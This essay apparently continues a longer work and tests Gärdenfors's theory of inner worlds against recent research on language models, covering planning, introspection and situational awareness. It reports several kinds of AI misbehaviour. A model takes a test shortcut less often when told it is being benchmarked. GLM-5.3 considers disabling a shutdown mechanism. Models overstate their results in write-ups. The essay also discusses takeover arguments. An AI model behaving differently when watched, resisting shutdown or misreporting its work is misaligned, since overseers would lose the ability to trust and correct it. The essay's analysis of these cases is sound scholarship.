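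A model that applied its general knowledge of AI models to itself would be more telling. An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, comes close to showing this. Two versions of Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that "this environment" was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that statement, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

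The added line doesn't say that shortcuts are bad. Fable 5.2 may have connected what it knew about benchmarks with the fact that it was now taking part in one. A simpler explanation is that training had linked words like "benchmark" with careful behaviour, so the line worked as a cue without any self-awareness. The comparison uses only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

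What models write while they reason doesn't resolve the matter either. OpenAI found that after reinforcement learning (training by reward), some of its models wrote elaborate speculation about how they were being tested. In some scenarios, this made it hard for the researchers to say whether a model thought it was in training. The models discuss their situation, but it is not clear that they have a settled belief about it.

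### Cued or detached?

The middle level also requires detached representations, which stand for things that need not be present. Brinck and Gärdenfors add that the subject generates them by itself, without needing sensory input to evoke them. These two requirements lead to different answers for a language model. Much of what it represents is detached if that only means able to be active without the thing being present. But the model computes nothing until it receives some text, and what it computes then depends on that text, so everything a prompted model represents may be cued rather than detached if "cued" means triggered by recent input.

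*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers decomposed the model's internal activity into millions of *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affect one another. When Haiku had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas became active, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". So the model had represented something absent and used it, but the word "Dallas" in the prompt had triggered the representation.

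Many human thoughts would also fail the strict reading, because something recent prompts them. The loose reading seems too generous, because a word's associations would count as detached representations. The question is harder for AI agents that work for hours, since most of their recent input may be text they wrote themselves. It is debatable whether such an agent is responding to a cue or generating the information by itself.

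An inner world must also be unified. Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku for this by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the language-independent part of the mechanism, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. In this respect Haiku is more like Gärdenfors's cat, which has a single concept of a mouse, than his snake. But the three languages don't share every feature, and English still seems to be the default.

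There is also evidence that a network can model a small world as a whole. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that networks trained to predict the next move in recorded games of Othello represent the state of the board, and that researchers can change the networks' predictions by altering this representation. The networks didn't play to win or choose what to observe, which counts against the claim that a passive subject can't have an inner world. Brinck and Gärdenfors could answer that the board representation isn't *for* the network, but they would then have to say what more is needed, since the network uses the representation to produce its output.

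### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning in Gulz's sense, because a poet who picks the last word of a line in advance has a goal and can write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green".

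This is good evidence that a representation of the last word can shape the words before it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and their examples are cases where it worked.

Three studies from 2026 tested openly available models for the same ability and reached different conclusions. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They averaged a model's internal activity over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the scaled difference at a single point near the end of the first line. In most models, this changed the second line's rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. It also changed the words leading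 up to the rhyme. For example, one model's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They said that a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In their simplest test, models completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to represent "accountant" in advance to write "an" rather than "a". Among the five Qwen-3 models whose internal mechanisms they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right in more than 80% of cases. It did worse when they suppressed its features for the planned word.

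Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had the models write a second line for each. The larger models usually wrote most of the line without using the rhyme, then drew on the first line for the sound near the end. Changing the rhyme features often changed the final word, but the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old one had. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan task by task, so the same model can prepare for "accountant" but not for a rhyme. An inner world, by contrast, should be available for any task.

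In the third study, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested a practical counterpart to the distinction between cued and detached representations. They asked whether a model writing a couplet has a plan for the rhyme at the line break or keeps referring back to the rhyme word in the first line. They could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. But a model may contain information that it doesn't use, so they also replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept relying on the original rhyme word, which was still in their input.

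Those models clearly have a cued representation of the rhyme. Gemma is more like a cat that keeps representing a mouse behind a curtain, which Brinck and Gärdenfors classed as an advanced form of cued representation. The result also helps explain why the studies disagree. Maar and colleagues chose whichever position worked best for each model, and in most models that was the rhyme word itself. Altering the activity there is like giving the model a different word to rhyme with, so it is weak evidence of a plan. However, both of the stricter studies found more signs of planning in larger models, and none of the three studies tested the leading models of 2026.

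### Can models observe their own states?

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from text, and had learned to do addition separately. A model's description of its own thinking therefore isn't evidence that it has observed that thinking. People are in a similar position if Gärdenfors is right that we don't perceive what produces our words.

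To avoid this problem, researchers put a known state into the model and check whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into them, then added the activity pattern for a concept in some trials. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and identified it correctly, for example as something to do with capital letters. It did so before the injection could have affected its earlier words, so it wasn't inferring the answer from what it had written. It may have made up other details in its reports.

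Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It almost always answered that no concept had been injected, although its inner layers contained a clear signal that one had. When they gave it a document beforehand arguing that AI systems can introspect, it detected 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%. False alarms rose by only 0.6%, so the document hadn't merely made the model more likely to answer yes. The model still identified the injected concept poorly. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts it was, out of about 3.2 bits for perfect identification if all nine were equally likely.

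So some models have limited access to their own internal states, but this needn't amount to self-awareness in Brinck and Gärdenfors's sense. In the test described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is told that a researcher can inject thoughts into its "mind". This gives it both the idea of an injected thought and the words for reporting one. A network that registers unusual activity could pass without representing itself as a subject, much as a car can display a warning light when its engine overheats.

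### Goals for a future model

The closest thing to the highest level comes from GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe its behaviour in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reviewing tests they had run at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For instance, it considered whether a bad action taken now could be reinforced and become more likely, or what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

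The Vietnamese news report *AI Trung Quốc có thể 'giả vờ ngoan'* (VnExpress, 2026) describes two cases involving the AI model GLM-5.3. In one, the model could have passed a faulty test with a wrong answer, but it declined because this might harm its successor. In the other, it considered disabling a shutdown mechanism to finish its task, then decided that this would set a dangerous precedent for future systems. The researchers found nothing similar in 8,000 runs of five other open models, but considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

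If we take this reasoning at face value, GLM-5.3 has goals for the future and connects a general fact, that training reinforces behaviour, with a belief about its own situation, as the dentist example requires. That belief was apparently mistaken, since Apollo was testing the model, not training it. But a mistaken belief of this kind still involves indexical self-awareness, as it does when someone goes to the dentist on the wrong day.

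Having a goal for the future is different from anticipating a future need. Like the apes that chose the hose, GLM-5.3 seems to already want what it is acting for, which is that future models behave well. It goes further than the apes in one respect, because it represents a later model that might be inclined to cheat, an inclination it doesn't act on now. If that later model counts as itself, it is representing its own future desires, which Brinck and Gärdenfors place at the highest level. But it is trying to prevent the desire, like someone who refuses a first cigarette for fear of a craving. Anticipatory planning would mean providing for a future need, and nothing in these examples suggests that GLM-5.3 expects to lack something.

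It is also unclear whether the later model counts as the same subject. According to the LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes describe later versions as their future selves. Brinck and Gärdenfors require continuity over time but allow gradual change. Continued training might meet this requirement, but a successor trained from scratch would have no more continuity with GLM-5.3 than a child has with a parent.

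Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of habits the model acquired during reinforcement learning, when it learned to work out what would earn a reward. Concern for future models could then be a by-product of guessing what a grader wants to read. The reasons a model writes down may also differ from what produced its answer, as Haiku's account of its arithmetic shows. To find out whether GLM-5.3 acts on a representation of its future self, researchers would have to alter that representation inside the model and see whether its choices change, as they did with the rabbit.

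## What does Gärdenfors say about whether AI can think, and has it held up?

In 2024 Gärdenfors published *Kan AI tänka? Om människor, djur och robotar* ("Can AI think? On humans, animals and robots"). He originally planned to call it "How Humans, Animals and Robots Think". The book opens with a long account of experiments on people and animals.

Sources differ on how firmly Gärdenfors answers the question in the title of his book *Kan AI tänka?*. Lund University's article about the book states that a computer "cannot think" and, unlike an animal, has no consciousness or intention. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström (2025) describes a more cautious position in his review. According to Bergström, Gärdenfors holds that the question has no definite answer because it depends on what "think" means. Gärdenfors also holds that nobody can tell whether an AI is conscious, because nobody knows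 how consciousness arises, and he sees no decisive argument for or against AI being able to reach people's general competence.

The blunt sentences are the university's wording, but Gärdenfors himself also denies that AI has intentions. In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) reviewed a book by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. He wrote that we cannot build machines with intentions and a will because we know too little about how these arise in humans. This is a poor reason, since engineers also know little about how people produce sentences, yet they have built machines that produce them.

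Some of his other reasons concern what AI systems can do, and evidence from 2026 bears directly on them. The rest concern needs, feelings, body chemistry and consciousness, and higher test scores would not show whether he is right about those.

### What a two-year-old can do

Gärdenfors told the university that a two-year-old is better at causal thinking than an artificial system. She knows what happens when she bites a friend. Children learn about cause and effect by falling over, building with blocks and throwing things.

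As a general claim, this is out of date. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Much of this work consists of changing something, seeing what happens and working out why. The agents are uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models.

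The same figures are evidence against the claim that AI cannot plan, at least if we judge by results, because an agent has to break several hours' work into steps and do them in a workable order. But Gärdenfors's definition of planning requires the agent to represent a goal while doing so, and the studies of rhyming couplets left open whether AI does this.

Gärdenfors's case rests mainly on the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, which is his measure of intelligence when he uses the word at all. He borrows the German psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as a general ability to consciously adapt one's thinking to new requirements. Gärdenfors wrote that AI systems fall short because they cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. A pilot, by contrast, can often manage an unforeseen situation by using judgment and experience.

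Gärdenfors's description of AI systems as backward-looking is wrong about mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models can't have found this proof in their training data, because nobody had written it. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, released the proof with a version that a computer can check step by step.

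That doesn't mean they can cope with anything new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and they still didn't fully solve the task. One possible reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, whereas inventing a method takes a sense of which experiments are worth running and when a result is disappointing, which is close to what Gärdenfors means by judgment.

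He also said that AI cannot interpret social signals or understand intentions. In his example, a two-year-old can understand why one person waves and another swats at a fly, while AI "sees" only two hand movements. His claim was already doubtful for written language before the book came out. According to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a group at Microsoft Research credited GPT-4 in 2023 with a grasp of everyday psychology in social situations. In the afterword to *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"), Häggström (2023) agreed with the group that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

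The models have more trouble with pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) identifies eleven causes of error, including misreading someone's intent, in 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at visual tasks that call for intuition. In 53% of these failures the model misjudged something visible, such as which way a person was facing, and in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Faulty abstract reasoning accounted for only 5%. These percentages cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often the models fail. When five or more models got a task wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

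Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) used *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy, to measure how often models fail. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Gärdenfors had thus noticed a real weakness, although in the best models the ability he described as missing is present but unreliable.

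Even this may favour people a little, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. In 2023, Häggström objected to a similar way of judging AI. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas had filled 50 pages with GPT-4's mistakes, including a multiplication that was off by 480, and concluded that it could not reason. Häggström replied that a being with GPT-4's talents could collect questions that are easy for it and hard for us, and conclude that people cannot reason.

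Some of Gärdenfors's remarks describe the chatbots of 2023 and no longer apply. He wrote that language models are limited to text, and that their answers become bland in a long conversation because they lose track of the context. Both visual tests used models that accept images, and an agent would not complete three hours' worth of research if it lost track of the context.

### Needs, feelings and chemistry

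Gärdenfors thinks of the brain as a servant that looks after the body's interests. This suggests that animals think because they have needs to meet, and it fits the university's complaint that AI has no incentives, opinions or empathy. In one experiment he cites, rats got a reward for pressing a lever, but they gave up the reward when pressing it also shocked another rat. A chatbot can write that it is sorry for the rat without giving anything up.

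A system could lack feelings however well it performs. Whether it could still think depends on what "thinking" means. Gärdenfors had earlier counted attention, memory and planning as thinking, and a system could in principle have these without caring about anything. If thinking includes caring, then by definition a system without feelings can't think.

Some people have compared GPT-4's supposed hundred billion artificial neurons with the similar number in a human brain. Gärdenfors answers that the brain also depends on dopamine, adrenaline and oxytocin, which have no counterparts in AI systems. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't show that thinking needs those substances. He had himself allowed that birds, which lack a mammal's neocortex, may have something like an inner world.

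He had also helped design a computer model of memory for a "conscious robot", proposed in *From Focused Thought to Reveries* (Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues, 2018), on which he was fourth author. One network identifies objects, another tracks where they are, and a third holds recent items in working memory. A single number, called gain, stands in for a brain chemical and controls how randomly the system moves from one memory to the next. Gain corresponds to a brain region that supplies most of the brain with that chemical, noradrenaline. Gärdenfors may have come to doubt such simplifications by 2024, or he may think that one number captures very little of what the chemistry does.

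The paper is also more definite than the book about what an AI would need. Balkenius and colleagues call an inner world indispensable for consciousness and give two minimal tests for one, both from research on infants. The system must show object permanence and pass the "A-not-B" test, in which an infant repeatedly finds a toy under box A, then watches someone hide it under box B. Infants of 7 to 10 months typically still look under A, while those over a year normally don't. The researchers used computer simulations to illustrate how their system could handle this task. Unlike a language model, it could also drift from one memory to another without any input, as if daydreaming. But they left emotions out, although they thought these might be the most fundamental component of consciousness.

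Landgrebe and Smith went further and argued that the complexity of living things makes human-level AI impossible. They claim that computers can model only *ergodic* systems, roughly those for which data collected over a long time become representative of the system's behaviour. They also claim that most natural systems, including the human body, are not ergodic, so no computer can reproduce human intelligence. Gärdenfors thought they were probably right about most natural systems but noted that they can't prove it. We might be able to describe an insect's behaviour fully even if its individual cells are unpredictable. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. Landgrebe and Smith also assume that a machine must model the brain to match what the brain achieves, but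 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture without doing so.

### Could anyone tell whether an AI is conscious?

Gärdenfors's caution about machine consciousness is easier to defend than his account of consciousness in people. In that account, human consciousness combines self-consciousness with a "core consciousness" that gives us experiences of the world and of what happens to us. Memories add the sense of a continuous self with a past and an expected future. Bergström objects that consciousness then both gives us our experiences and consists of them. If consciousness is just our experiences, which change all the time, we might have to say that a person has different consciousnesses, or even different selves, at different times.

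The book discusses five theories of how consciousness arises. One, common among AI researchers, is the computational theory that consciousness is a certain kind of computation. Bergström finds this crazy. He says computers can hold conversations and play chess as people do, but behaviour is not the same as experience. He is right that behaviour alone doesn't prove experience. But by the same reasoning, a machine's odd or clumsy behaviour doesn't prove that it lacks experience, so his objection doesn't support the university's flat denial.

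Gärdenfors also suggests that experience might help animals live together, because an animal may have to experience its own experiences before it can recognise that others have them. Bergström answers that bees and ants, as far as we know, manage a social life without experiences. Gärdenfors could reply that bees don't cooperate by guessing what other bees feel. Language models are a harder case for him, because they do answer questions about what people think and feel. If they can do this without experience, then experience isn't necessary for it, though it may still be how animals evolved the ability.

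The philosopher Kathinka Evers, interviewed by Holm Bodin (2026) in *Artificial consciousness*, says that animals and artificial systems differ so much in substance, structure and function that a machine's sentience, if it had any, might be very unlike ours. The impression that an AI "seems conscious" would then reflect a bias in the observer. Evers considers it "monumentally dangerous" to develop conscious machines whose minds we might be unable to detect or understand.

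### What does fluent language show?

Gärdenfors does not make this argument himself, but his theory of how thinking evolved suggests a reason why fluent conversation is poor evidence that an AI system has a mind. In his account, language came last in human evolution and depends on an inner world, so a person who speaks fluently must already have one. A language model need not have developed in that order, because it started with text written by people who had inner worlds and may have learned to continue that text without acquiring an inner world itself.

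The inference partly answers an argument by Häggström. In 2022 researchers gave PaLM, a Google language model, a riddle about a man at a world-famous museum in France. The artist of the museum's best-known painting reminds the man of his favourite childhood cartoon character, and PaLM had to name the country that the object in the character's hand comes from. It reasoned from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo da Vinci, then to the Ninja Turtle Leonardo and his katana, and answered "Japan". Häggström says that anyone who would take this answer as a sign of intelligence if he gave it must do the same for PaLM, or be guilty of discrimination.

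If intelligence means solving problems, he is right. But how strongly words point to an inner world depends on how the speaker learned to produce them. We also have other reasons to think Häggström has an inner world, such as his being human, and those reasons don't apply to PaLM.

But fluency isn't evidence against an inner world either. A system that has to predict text may do better if it models what the text is about, much as the Othello networks came to represent the board. Gärdenfors's claim that language models find patterns in words but do not understand their meaning goes further than his own theory supports.

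### Too intelligent, or too stupid?

Gärdenfors doesn't believe that AI will become so intelligent that it takes over. If it does take over, he writes, it may be because people are too stupid. He wants us to fear how people use AI, not AI itself. In the Lund University article, he points out that the systems already steering our decisions and attention are simple. YouTube, for example, doesn't need advanced AI to pick a slightly more spectacular video each time. He also mentions racist and sexist patterns in training data, which people have to correct.

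Gärdenfors names Häggström, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark among those who take the opposite view. In a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is the most fateful question facing humanity"), Häggström (2025) argues that to take power, an AI needs to be sufficiently better than us at a broad enough range of the relevant skills, but doesn't need every human ability, such as tying a shoelace. Language is probably one of the relevant skills, since people exercise so much power through words, and software development may matter even more. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument*, Häggström (2022) had already criticised the idea that AI is harmless as long as it lacks common sense.

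This is a strong reply to anyone who infers safety from a list of things AI can't do. A system that is very good at persuasion and programming could still be dangerous even if it makes mistakes about which way a person in a picture is facing. The reply does not show that a takeover is likely, because that also depends on the system's goals.

A lack of feelings doesn't make a machine safe either. In his Lund talk, Häggström quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine is so powerful that we can't switch it off once we have started it, the purpose we build into it had better be the one we really want. In *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström makes the point with a joke in which the philosopher John Searle stands on a hill with a megaphone while machines destroy the world, telling everyone to stay calm because machines can't have real desires.

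Gärdenfors also objects that nobody has a clear idea of how to build a superintelligent program. He complains that researchers often imply a program will improve itself once it reaches a certain level, without explaining how. Häggström points to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, who expect AI to match the best human AI developers in 2027. Companies could then put hundreds of thousands of copies to work, and superintelligence would follow within months. Häggström stresses how uncertain this is. OpenAI's agents now do a substantial part of AI development work, but the models in Epoch AI's test could not supply the new ideas it also needs. So there is now a partly working answer to how a program could improve itself, but it is unclear how far it leads.

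Gärdenfors also trusts people to stay in charge. He says AI systems depend entirely on us and would stop working if we switched them off. They can review mammograms precisely, but they lack judgment in unusual cases, so someone must supervise them. Häggström doubts that supervision will last. He cites a study in *Nature* in which doctors who used an AI system diagnosed less accurately than the system did alone. The study covered only diagnosis by text, and he thinks it far too early to say that AI has surpassed doctors. But he argues that if human involvement makes results worse, companies will drop people to be more efficient, and any that keep them involved on principle will lose to those that don't.

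Gärdenfors and Häggström are closer here than their slogans suggest, because Gärdenfors also complains that we let machines choose for us. He treats this as a failing that people could correct, since "ultimately it is humans who determine how the systems are used". Häggström thinks people may lose that control because of competition. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's own chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. If even he can't simply slow the work down, Häggström's worry about competition looks more realistic than Gärdenfors's confidence.
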